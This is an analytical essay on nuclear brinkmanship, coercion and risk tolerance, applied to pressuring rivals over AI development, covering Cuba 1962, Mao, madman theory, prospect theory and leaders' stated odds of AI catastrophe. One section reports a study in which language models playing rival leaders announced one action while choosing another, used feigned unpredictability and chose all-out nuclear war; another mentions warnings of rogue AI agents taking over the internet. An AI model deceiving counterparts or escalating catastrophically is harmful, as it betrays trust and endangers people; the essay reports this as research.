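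In principle, Castro could have strengthened the Soviet position. If the Americans thought he might fire the missiles, they faced a danger that Khrushchev could not call off, and in Schelling's theory such a danger is a source of pressure. Khrushchev understood this, and told Novotný that the Americans' greatest fear was that the Cubans had the missiles and would start a war. Yet he gave up the advantage by assuring Kennedy that Soviet officers held the missiles and would not fire them without orders from Moscow. He may have done so because an uncontrolled Castro was as dangerous to the Soviet Union as to the United States.

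Castro may also have hurried Khrushchev's retreat. In a letter of 30 October in Khrushchev and Castro's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), Khrushchev told Castro that after such an alarming cable, further consultation would have wasted time while the Americans attacked. This explanation was convenient, because Castro was furious that nobody had consulted him. But Khrushchev gave a similar account the same day to Novotný, who had no such grievance. In both accounts, Castro's warning of an attack made Khrushchev hurry. Castro's nuclear proposal left him "completely aghast", but he did not say that it changed his decision.

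Cuban forces also made the situation harder to control. Castro mobilised fifty anti-aircraft batteries with orders to shoot. On 27 October, a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Khrushchev, who blamed the Cubans, told Castro the next day that the shootdown would help the Americans who wanted war. Two days later, he called it a useful act because it had ended without complications, although that outcome did not make it any less dangerous.

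Castro's own statements suggest that he understood the risk of nuclear war and accepted it. He later told a Soviet envoy that the Cubans had been ready to die in a nuclear war and had hoped that the Soviet Union would do the same for them. Khrushchev, however, told Novotný that Castro either had no idea what such a war was or was blinded by revolutionary passion. Even Castro made some concessions to the danger, agreeing on 28 October that Cuban batteries would hold their fire during the negotiations.

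Castro's boldness led the Soviets to remove the nuclear weapons still in Cuba. The National Security Archive (2012) counts 80 nuclear-armed cruise missiles, 12 warheads for short-range rockets and 6 nuclear bombs that the settlement did not cover, because the Americans did not know about them. Khrushchev intended to let the Cubans take them over gradually. But in November, Castro ordered his forces to fire on low-flying American planes and told Cuba's representative at the United Nations to use the tactical nuclear weapons as leverage. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, was in Havana trying to save the alliance, and he concluded that leaving the weapons there would be reckless. On 22 November, he told Castro that the Soviets would remove them all.

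### Mao's words and Mao's conduct

Khrushchev thought the crisis had also refuted Mao Zedong, who often called imperialism and its atomic bombs a paper tiger. Khrushchev told Novotný that this tiger could give you a nice bite in the backside.

In November 1957, Mao told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. But imperialism would be gone, he said, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would recover in time. If he meant this literally, his resolve should have been extremely high, because he did not mind disaster very much if it brought about what he most wanted.

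Mao had a chance to show it the next year. On 23 August 1958, his artillery began shelling Jinmen, also called Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese coast. China's rival Nationalist government on Taiwan, an American ally, held the island, and in September American warships began escorting its supply convoys. Ye Fei, the general who commanded the shelling, wrote in his memoirs that Mao ordered him to fire only on Nationalist ships and not to shoot back even if the Americans fired first. China resumed talks with the United States that month. In October, Mao suspended the shelling and then limited it to every other day, and the Nationalists kept the island.

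Mao was willing to start a crisis with the United States, but he tried hard to keep it from becoming a war. He was careful again in 1969, when fighting on the Soviet border led Soviet officials to hint at a strike on China's nuclear sites. China agreed to border talks, and many of its leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise attack.

Mao could have meant what he said in 1957 and still behaved this way, because a leader might accept enormous losses for the worldwide victory of socialism but very little risk for a minor gain like the island of Jinmen. But a government that used the speech to predict his behaviour in 1958 would have been badly wrong.

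Mao also had reasons to talk like this whatever his true limit was. China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964, so it could not answer a nuclear attack in kind, and a country without that ability is harder to blackmail if it seems unafraid of an attack. He also wanted the Soviet Union to stand up to the United States, and he risked little by giving the speech. Castro's letter is better evidence of willingness to accept disaster, because he wrote it privately, to an ally who might have acted on it, when he expected an attack within days. Public boasts about accepting catastrophe to win an AI race are closer to Mao's speech, at least while the choice is far off.

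### Counting who won

Anyone can pick crises to suit an argument, so some political scientists have looked for patterns across many of them. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) collected 52 nuclear crisis dyads, each pairing one state with one opponent. He found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win, even after he accounted for conventional military strength and for states choosing which crises to enter. He also found some support for the view that the political stakes affect who wins.

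Kroenig's explanation is that superiority increases resolve, because a state with the larger arsenal might expect to suffer less in a nuclear war and so can tolerate more risk. By Powell's formula, though, this effect should be small unless the advantage is overwhelming. There is little sign of it in the Cuban missile crisis. When General Curtis LeMay, the head of the American air force, urged bolder action partly because the United States had more nuclear weapons, Kennedy replied that they were talking about the destruction of a country.

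The sample is also smaller than it looks. Its 52 dyads describe only 26 confrontations, because the data set lists each pair of states twice, once from each side. Some of those confrontations belong to the same crisis.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in the same journal issue. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) covers more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that were meant to change another state's behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such threats work best when the coercer could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are no good for seizing things, and using them would have severe consequences for the coercer.

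Both results could be correct because the studies tested different things. Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other, and a state could win by keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only attempts to change another state's behaviour, and compared coercers with and without nuclear weapons. A large arsenal might help a government keep what it has but do little to make a rival change its behaviour, which is what a demand to halt an AI project would require.

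Neither study measured how much risk a leader would have accepted. To test whether the more resolute side wins, researchers would have to estimate each leader's resolve without looking at the outcome, and then check who gave way. They could base the estimate on what he stood to lose or the risks he had run before. If they instead judged Khrushchev less resolute than Kennedy because he withdrew, "more resolute" would just mean "won", and no crisis could contradict the claim.

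Even with good estimates, the crises that happen are not a fair sample of disputes. Suppose a leader is so reckless that his rivals give way in eight disputes out of ten before any crisis begins. They stand firm only in the two they care about most, and win both. He gets his way in 80 per cent of disputes, but a list of crises would show only his two losses. Kroenig's correction for selection addresses this sort of problem, but it can use only what outsiders can observe, which excludes a leader's private limit.

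Historians do not agree on who won the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev told Novotný that the Soviet Union had won because it had extracted a promise not to invade Cuba. A Pentagon study written about two weeks after the crisis attributed the outcome to American readiness for serious military action. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) points out that the study was written without knowledge of the agreement on the missiles in Turkey, which stayed secret for almost three decades. A survey of the scholarship, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, finds that recent histories tend to describe the outcome as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. A data set that records the crisis as an American victory omits most of this.

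### Whether leaders really lose control

Schelling's threat assumes that leaders can lose control of a crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has questioned whether this happens. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) describes his article on July 1914, the case that did most to persuade American strategists that a great war could begin without anyone choosing it. Trachtenberg found almost no evidence for the usual view that military plans took over and the statesmen lost control. He argued that after weeks of stressful negotiation, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace and let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control".

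The political scientists Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated this interpretation with Trachtenberg in 1991, and it remains contested. If he is right, strategists lose their main historical example of inadvertent war, but chance could still matter in a nuclear crisis. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, two of Hymans's co-contributors, accept that an accident cannot start a war by itself, because somebody has to decide how to respond. They argue that this decision is unpredictable, since leaders under stress may lose control of themselves or their subordinates. If the Soviet submarine crew had fired their torpedo in 1962, someone on board would have made that choice, rather than Kennedy or Khrushchev.

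This matters when the opponent is a leader who accepts risk. In Schelling's chess game, the die is equally dangerous whoever is playing, but if disaster requires both an accident and a decision to escalate, the danger depends on who makes that decision. Suppose a stand-off has a 10 per cent chance of producing a serious incident each month. If the opponent would escalate after one incident in twenty, the monthly risk of disaster is 0.5 per cent. If he would escalate after one in two, the same pressure from the coercer carries a 5 per cent risk, ten times as high.

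Another contributor, Joshua Rovner, suggests that threats of this kind may neither move the target nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott agree that there are many reasons to expect them to fail, but consider their overall effect unclear. Janice Gross Stein points to a different approach in the war in Ukraine. When Russia made nuclear threats, American officials avoided vague threats of their own and warned that the United States would respond with severe conventional force if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon.

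### Limited victories

*Threading the Needle*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines whether definite conventional threats succeed. It identifies 13 demands that one nuclear power made of another and backed at least partly by threatening a limited conventional success. Only five worked, and in all five the coercer had both a workable limited operation and secure nuclear forces. Two of the 13 come from the war in Ukraine, which had not ended when the study appeared.

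The study's best evidence is a comparison of two crises between India and Pakistan. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India could drive them out without crossing the line, and it ordered its air force not to cross it. By early July, Indian forces had retaken the most important heights, and Pakistan announced it would withdraw.

In December 2001, militants attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised over 500,000 troops for eight months and demanded, among other things, that Pakistan extradite twenty criminals and stop supporting insurgents in Kashmir. But Pakistan had strong defences near the border, and India would have needed at least four to six weeks to take even small areas of its territory. Some Pakistani officers said openly that India was too weak to force Pakistan to submit. Pakistan promised to restrain the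 insurgents but only partly did so, and it did not extradite the twenty criminals.

Both countries cared deeply about Kashmir in each crisis, and the nuclear balance had barely changed, so neither resolve nor nuclear superiority explains very well why India succeeded the first time and failed the second. But India's ability to win something quickly without a large war had changed.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and knowing how a crisis ended may influence a researcher's judgment of what options the coercer had. The study counts Cuba as a success for this kind of threat, but the example is doubtful because the study describes the American option as only "somewhat limited" and Kennedy himself feared that an attack would spread.

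These threats also rely on chance more than they might seem to. A target that has suffered a limited defeat could still escalate to reverse it, but it gives way partly because escalation might end in nuclear war. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, sought American help in ending the 1999 war because he feared a wider conflict as well as defeat. Unlike in brinkmanship, the target cannot just wait for the other side to lose its nerve, because the defeat stands if it does nothing.

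A leader who accepts risk may be willing to escalate at that point. Khrushchev did not want to defend Cuba with tactical nuclear weapons, but a leader with Castro's priorities might have used them. Against such a leader, a limited victory should work best if escalation could not reverse it, because he would then be risking disaster with no chance of recovering what he had lost.

### Schelling's threat over Taiwan

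The United States may not be able to count on a limited victory in a conflict over Taiwan. China's military is improving rapidly and its determination to achieve reunification seems to be hardening, while many people doubt that the United States is able or willing to defend the island. Seibt (2026), an American army strategist writing for the Army War College in August, starts from this weakness and suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance could make up for some of the lost credibility.

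Seibt argues that China could not be sure of keeping a war small, even if it expected to defeat Taiwan quickly. The United States might feel compelled to intervene to protect its reputation with allies, and Japan and South Korea might join in. The fighting could then become nuclear through miscalculation or the pressure of events. War would also disrupt trade and might turn the Chinese public against the Communist Party. Seibt thinks a nuclear exchange would be so severe that even a low probability of one could deter China. He adds that American policy documents from 2018 and 2022 left open the possibility of limited nuclear use.

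The Berlin crisis of 1961 offers some support. There, too, the United States was defending a distant place against a stronger local power, and Khrushchev stopped when he came to believe that the United States might fight. But the Soviet Union then had only four launch sites for missiles that could reach the United States. *Threading the Needle* cites analysts who think that China's growing arsenal will make American nuclear threats harder to believe.

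Seibt expects the danger of escalation to restrain both countries, but American restraint could make it harder to deter China. In Schram's model, added risk helps a defender only if it deters the challenger before it makes the defender unwilling to fight. The United States would therefore have to be willing to fight at a level of risk that China would not accept, over Taiwan, which Seibt says matters enormously to the Chinese Communist Party.

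Seibt admits that the threat works only if China's leaders regard uncontrolled escalation as a real possibility and find it intolerable. The less they fear a wider war, or the more they trust themselves to manage one, the weaker the deterrent. He also notes other analysts' warning that a risk-acceptant China could use the same tactic against the United States, for example by threatening to strike the American homeland unless Washington backed down. He calls the strategy "deeply unsatisfying and ultimately unsustainable" and leaves open what could replace it.

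## Experiments on people and language models in simulated crises

In a simulated crisis, researchers can change the leader or raise the chance of an accident, which they can't do with a real one like the Cuban missile crisis. But the players won't suffer the disaster themselves. Some researchers have used members of the public as players, and others have used language models.

### Chance when leaders still choose

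Schelling's threat takes part of the decision away from the coercer. Powell objected that if both sides' nuclear forces would survive an attack, only an accident or an irrational act could start a war, and he thought an irrational act implausible. Pauly and McDermott reply that ordinary emotion makes such an act plausible. A leader in full command of his forces may still do something he did not plan because he is angry or afraid. Rivals know this about each other, which gives each of them a reason to back down.

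Accidents are one source of this danger, because an angry leader is probably more likely to treat a stray aircraft as the start of an attack. Leaders also differ in their self-control when a rival humiliates or provokes them. If a coercer publicly orders a rival to shut down an AI project, the order may anger the rival's leader and so make war more likely, which gives the coercer's threat some force. But it also makes obeying more humiliating, so the leader may become less willing to give way as the danger rises.

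Finally, leaders do not fully control other people. When Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba in 1962 without Moscow's permission, Kennedy had to decide what the act meant. Pauly and McDermott point out that people easily misjudge an adversary's motives in such cases. A leader who already feels under attack may assume that an officer's mistake reflects the rival government's policy.

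In this account, a threat is stronger when the other side is more afraid of an irrational choice. A coercer's anger can therefore make its threat more effective, but a target's anger can make the threat fail, because an enraged target may feel little fear even while frightening everyone else. The theory does not predict whether fear or anger will have more influence on a particular leader, so a historian could explain almost any outcome afterwards by citing one or the other.

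### Gambling to avoid a loss

Experiments show more clearly how people choose when they face a loss. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. Four-fifths took the sure gain. When the gains were changed to losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble would cost them more on average.

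Two years later, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as leaving 400 people to die, only 22 per cent chose it and the rest chose the gamble.

In Powell's formula, a leader's resolve depends only on how he values winning, submitting and disaster. These results suggest that it also depends on what he compares those outcomes with. A leader who sees AI dominance as something his country already has will see stopping as a loss, while one who sees it as something still to be won will see stopping as a missed gain. The first leader should accept more risk, even if stopping would leave both in the same position. A coercer would then do better to make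 its demand early, before the rival's leader is used to being ahead, and to offer something he can count as a gain.

Very small risks can have the opposite effect. In another of the 1979 questions, 83 per cent preferred a sure loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss was the same. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give very small probabilities too much weight. That should help a coercer who threatens a small chance of disaster and asks for a minor concession, but it should help little if he asks a rival to give up what the rival regards as his country's future. The questions were also hypothetical, and answers about modest sums of money may be a poor guide to decisions about national ruin.

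### Whether it pays to seem reckless

According to the "madman theory", which Ellsberg and Schelling outlined and President Nixon embraced, a leader who seems mad can make threats that nobody would believe from a sane one. In most studies of the theory, the reckless leader is the coercer. The results are still relevant when the reckless leader is the target, because a leader who refuses to stop an AI project is likely to threaten anyone who interferes.

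Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. Most earlier research was less favorable to the madman theory. But Schwartz also found that seeming mad significantly hurts a leader at home, which could cancel some of the advantage. According to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, the American public values competence and tends to disapprove of a leader it considers mad, so foreign governments may doubt that he will have enough support to carry out his threats.

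The article's example is President Trump, who paused his tariffs for 90 days before any country had made a deal, after the American public and businesses reacted badly. His opponents could conclude that he had a limit after all. But a government can reverse a tariff after seeing how much it hurts, which it could not do with a nuclear war. Public disapproval would also restrain a leader less if he did not have to face elections.

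The political scientist Roseanne McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, studied real leaders instead. She examined whether other states started military disputes with leaders reputed to be mad, and whether they responded militarily when such leaders started the disputes.

A reputation for madness made leaders more likely to be targeted. Even a slight one made them about 1.4 times as likely to be targeted as leaders without one. In disputes they had started, a strong reputation for madness generally hurt leaders or at least did not help them. A slight one helped if the leader's country had less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military capabilities.

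This result about weaker countries appeared only after McManus corrected an error in her measure of military capabilities, so it warrants some caution. Seeming slightly mad might help the leader of a weak country in a crisis he starts, but her other results suggest that the weaker his country is, the more the reputation encourages others to challenge him.

Existing hostility could explain part of the pattern. States may call a leader mad because they are already hostile to him, and hostile states start more disputes. McManus measured each reputation a year before the dispute and checked for pro-Western bias, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

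She attributes the harm to targets not trusting a madman to leave them in peace once they give in. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which summarizes a talk on survey experiments about the madman theory, also reports that seeming mad makes threats more believable but promises of peace less so, particularly when the reputation for madness is very strong. Samuel Seitz, in MIT Center for International Studies' *Do madman tactics work?*, also lists the difficulty of reassuring targets among the reasons these tactics tend to fail.

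Whether a threat works may also depend on the kind of madness a leader shows. An interviewee quoted by All Rise News, drawing on McManus's research, says that a leader with extreme preferences in a particular situation may succeed in pressing an adversary to give in. Adversaries resist a leader who seems not to understand the consequences of anything he does. A leader who would risk catastrophe for AI dominance but otherwise behaved sensibly would be closer to the first type.

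Even so, such a leader would have trouble reassuring his rivals. They might believe that he would fight to protect his project, but they would also have to consider what he would do to them once it succeeded. They would have more reason to stop him early if he seemed more willing to accept catastrophe.

### What the public can tell us about leaders

Unlike the record of real disputes, a survey experiment can show that one detail in a story caused a difference in people's answers, because the researcher randomly assigns which version each person reads. Surveys are also direct evidence about voters, so Schwartz's findings on domestic disapproval are more reliable than any estimate of how a foreign leader would react.

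Ordinary respondents are poor substitutes for heads of state in a crisis. They have no advisers or secret intelligence, they do not go days without sleep, and they lose nothing if they choose war. People who reach the top of a government may also be unusually willing to take risks. Pauly and McDermott stress that people differ greatly in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions, and an average across respondents hides these differences.

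Suppose 90 of 100 survey respondents give way when the danger rises and the other 10 become more determined. The survey would show that the threat works, but a risk-acceptant leader is like one of the 10, and the same threat against him would make matters worse. To learn about such a leader, researchers would have to identify risk-acceptant respondents beforehand and report their answers separately.

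### A nuclear crisis played by language models

Language models can play through long simulated crises that would be expensive to stage with people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns in all.

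The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons and a cautious leader. State Beta had a larger army, and its leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next action.
2. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
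3. Both actions took effect together. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a larger gap between the actions meant a larger gain. A lead of five points won the game.

Payne also built in accidents. Each turn, the models rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Once a model went as far as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, its action had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of going wrong, depending on the rating. An accident made the action one to three steps more aggressive, and only the side responsible knew that it was unintended.

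The 21 games produced 46 accidents, with at least one in 18 of them. The models took 268 nuclear-level actions, not counting final turns, which could add at most 42. The accident rate was therefore at least about 15 per cent, the rate set for when a model rated the risk of miscalculation as high. It seems that the models usually rated that risk as high and carried on anyway.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Schelling's threat requires the target to see a danger that neither side fully controls, but these targets saw only an aggressive rival. A coercer might do better by making its loss of control obvious. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that suggest nuclear threats backed by automated launch systems may be more believable because humans have less control over them.

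### How often threats produced retreat

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which could be threats or strikes. For actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, Payne gives 18 per cent in his main text and 14 per cent in an appendix. The appendix figure is based on 4 de-escalations in 28 cases, so one more would raise it to 18 per cent.

Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" had similar results. Of 285 such threats, 77 (27 per cent) were followed by de-escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and often failed to act on them, so the total mostly reflects how opponents treated one unconvincing player. But the rate was only slightly higher, at 29 per cent, for Claude, which made just 34 threats and usually acted on its warnings.

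Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but his counts support only a weaker claim, because the remaining 73 per cent of explicit threats include both cases where the opponent escalated and cases where it carried on as before. He also does not report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military or diplomatic actions, so we cannot tell whether a nuclear threat made retreat more or less likely.

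The finding that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use also needs care, because it counts every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, including some threats to destroy cities. Some smaller counts are inconsistent, such as the number of comeback victories, which is eight in one place and twelve in another.

No model chose any of the eight actions that Payne classed as de-escalatory, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest choice, made 45 times, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which many governments would call a withdrawal.

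The rules gave the models little reason to retreat, because the less aggressive side lost territory automatically. The instructions also warned of dire results for a side that backed down or lost, such as allies defecting or the government falling. And a side could gain territory by making the greater threat, even if its opponent was not frightened. In a game between two copies of Claude, one copy was almost four points behind on turn 5. On turn 7, it threatened the other's cities and won, although the losing copy was still making a lesser nuclear threat.

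### Unpredictability as a tactic

The three models played very differently. Wins in the table leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won with no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announced intention | 72% | 75% | 50% |
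| Turns that treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Opponents' ratings of its announcements as not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

Gemini came closest to the madman theory. It wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", and after one accident it planned to benefit from seeming more reckless than it was. It was also the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. But its opponents distrusted it, and it won the fewest games. Some of its language about unpredictability came from the instructions, which described Beta's leader as unpredictable. The instructions can't explain the whole difference between the models, because every model played both leaders and GPT-5.2 never used unpredictability as a strategy.

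Claude's unpredictability was more selective. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once its actions reached the middle of the scale, where the nuclear options begin, 70 per cent of them went further than it had announced. Opponents could see this pattern in their record of its recent moves but still failed to adjust.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and showed it, and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, it used or threatened nuclear weapons at the tactical level or above in every game. Twice, an accident turned its choice into all-out nuclear war. Both times, Gemini had just predicted a milder action, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. A rival's past caution was therefore a poor guide to what it would do when it was about to lose for good.

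The deadline may not have been the only cause. The crises with deadlines also had different storylines from those without. In two of them, players were told that they faced destruction, and in one, that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding.

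He published these results in February 2026 and expected newer versions to replace all three models soon, and they have. He said some follow-up work was already under way. The code is public, so other researchers can run the same crises with later models. Until they report results, it would be unsafe to assume that the newer models play the same way.

### Does a risk-tolerant player yield when danger rises?

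The experiments on people suggest that whether they yield to a threat of catastrophe depends on how much they would lose by yielding. Kahneman and Tversky's participants accepted a small loss to avoid a tiny chance of a huge one, but most gambled when the alternative was a heavy loss. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly. In a simulated contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. With the same forces but no deadline, it had usually preferred to wait.

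Neither kind of experiment tested whether a player known to tolerate risk would yield as the danger grew. The madman studies examine how people respond to a leader who seems reckless, rather than the leader's own response to danger. Payne gave one leader a high tolerance for risk, but he reported retreats by model and not by role. He found that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, so telling a model to accept risk may have changed its behaviour less than one might expect.

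One game suggests that Gemini, the most erratic player, became less aggressive when the danger fell. Each side had been told that the other was about to attack. Claude began by pulling its forces back, and Gemini then de-escalated too. Claude went on to escalate gradually and won. A leader who had learned from this experience would be less likely to respond to restraint by de-escalating again.

The models may also be poor stand-ins for people. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The disaster in Payne's own game was also not really shared, because the rules recognised mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out nuclear attack on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win, so pressing on was much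 less reckless than in Schelling's chess game.

Schelling's die would make a better test. Researchers could first measure how much risk each player accepts, then pair the players and let either one end the danger by giving up a prize. On each turn, some pairs would face a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything, and others a one-in-six chance. If the players who accept the most risk gave up sooner at one in six but won no less often, that would fit Nalebuff's result that risk that accumulates faster changes only how long the contest lasts. If they held on for just as many turns, a coercer who raised the danger against them would mainly make disaster more likely.

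## How much risk AI leaders accept in practice

Researchers cannot have the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, play Schelling's game with a real die. But several people who build advanced AI have said publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is, and have kept building. A company head who believes that his work has a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster does not necessarily have far more resolve than a leader who stops at 10 per cent, and a coercer can infer little about presidents from his choice.

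### The odds that builders state

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger agreed and put his own odds of human extinction at over 10 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that his estimate covered the next ten years.

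Other people then offered their own odds. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) called this a bidding war in *We're all going to die?* and listed 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These three figures come from earlier interviews and estimate different things.

| Speaker | Part in building AI | Odds | Of what |
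|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Leads alignment research at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Hinton, 2024 | None since he left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction within thirty years |
| Musk, 2024 | Founded xAI | 10–20% | AI ending humanity |
| Amodei, 2023 | Heads Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |

Hinton gave his figure on BBC radio in December 2024. Musk had told a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton, who was already giving similar odds, so the two figures are close to being one estimate. Amodei's range comes from a podcast and covers misuse of AI and conflict between states as well as loss of control. *On AI Doom* quotes a later version, a 25 per cent chance of a "really, really bad outcome", which need not mean extinction. The same essay repeats Sam Altman's remark in 2015, the year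 he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies in the meantime. It is hard to know how seriously he meant it.

Of these four, only Musk and Amodei decide what a company builds. Hinton no longer builds AI, so his odds are no evidence of how much risk he would run to build it, and Hubinger does not have the final say at Anthropic.

Gunitsky objects that such percentages express only subjective confidence, since nobody has past cases from which to calculate a frequency. That is a good reason not to treat them as forecasts, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on the risk a leader perceives, however he arrived at it. A more serious doubt is whether the speakers act on their numbers. An executive loses nothing by naming a figure on a podcast, and he may gain from describing his product as powerful enough to end the world. Coxon insisted that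 the warnings were not a marketing stunt. He is more credible on this than an executive because he was giving up his job, though he was describing other people's beliefs.

### Why building does not reveal resolve

Powell's formula for resolve assumes that a leader who gives way escapes the disaster. A company head who stops building does not escape it if others carry on. Let *a* be the chance of disaster if he builds and *b* the chance if he stays out. If he stays out and no disaster comes, he has lost the race. With Powell's values for winning, losing and disaster, a company head whose resolve is *R* does at least as well by building when

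a ≤ R + (1 − R)b

So the lowest resolve consistent with his decision to build is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

or zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and builds anyway.

| Chance of catastrophe he expects if he stays out | Lowest resolve consistent with building |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 25% or more | 0% |

If an AI leader builds despite seeing a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, we can infer that he is willing to run that risk only if he thinks the world would be safe without him. If he thinks the danger would be the same or greater without him, even a very cautious person in his position would build. Musk and Amodei both have rivals who would carry on without them, and Tan's saviour premium gives each a further reason to build.

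The companies cannot all be safer than average, but each head may sincerely believe that his is. He may also overestimate *b*, because the other companies might feel less hurried and take more care than they do now if his left the race. A company head who stated *b* as well as *a* would tell outsiders much more about his resolve, but none of the four statements in the first table includes *b*.

### What holding back would reveal

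A company head's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of how much risk he accepts than his predictions are. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, describes Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a warning that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

Holding back a model would be a bigger sacrifice for the head of an AI company than writing an essay about AI risk, because rivals could catch up or pull ahead. It would also be some evidence that the leader is not indifferent to disaster, since someone who was indifferent would have little reason to delay a product, except perhaps to protect the company's reputation after alarming headlines.

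A short delay would still not reveal how much risk he would accept. If rivals kept training, it might hardly postpone dangerous capabilities, and he would remain in the race. Either a cautious person who thought that stopping alone would achieve little or an ambitious one making a token gesture might do this. A pause long enough to lose the company its lead would be much harder to explain as a gesture.

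### What the two governments said and did

Company heads cannot retaliate for an attack on a data centre or agree to a treaty, so a coercer who threatens war has to frighten a president. Presidents have said much less than company heads about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping is reported to have given a probability when they met in Washington in September 2026.

Their governments had spent months preparing to discuss AI. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first talks under the Trump administration would take place before Xi's visit.

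At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should keep AI under human control. Trump called AI a technology that bears on the future of humanity. Both remarks come from People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), a state media account that stresses harmony throughout.

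Trump sees beating China as the main thing in the AI race, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. He intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had both rebuffed recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down. Musk sat at their table at the state dinner, so they had the chance to hear the warnings.

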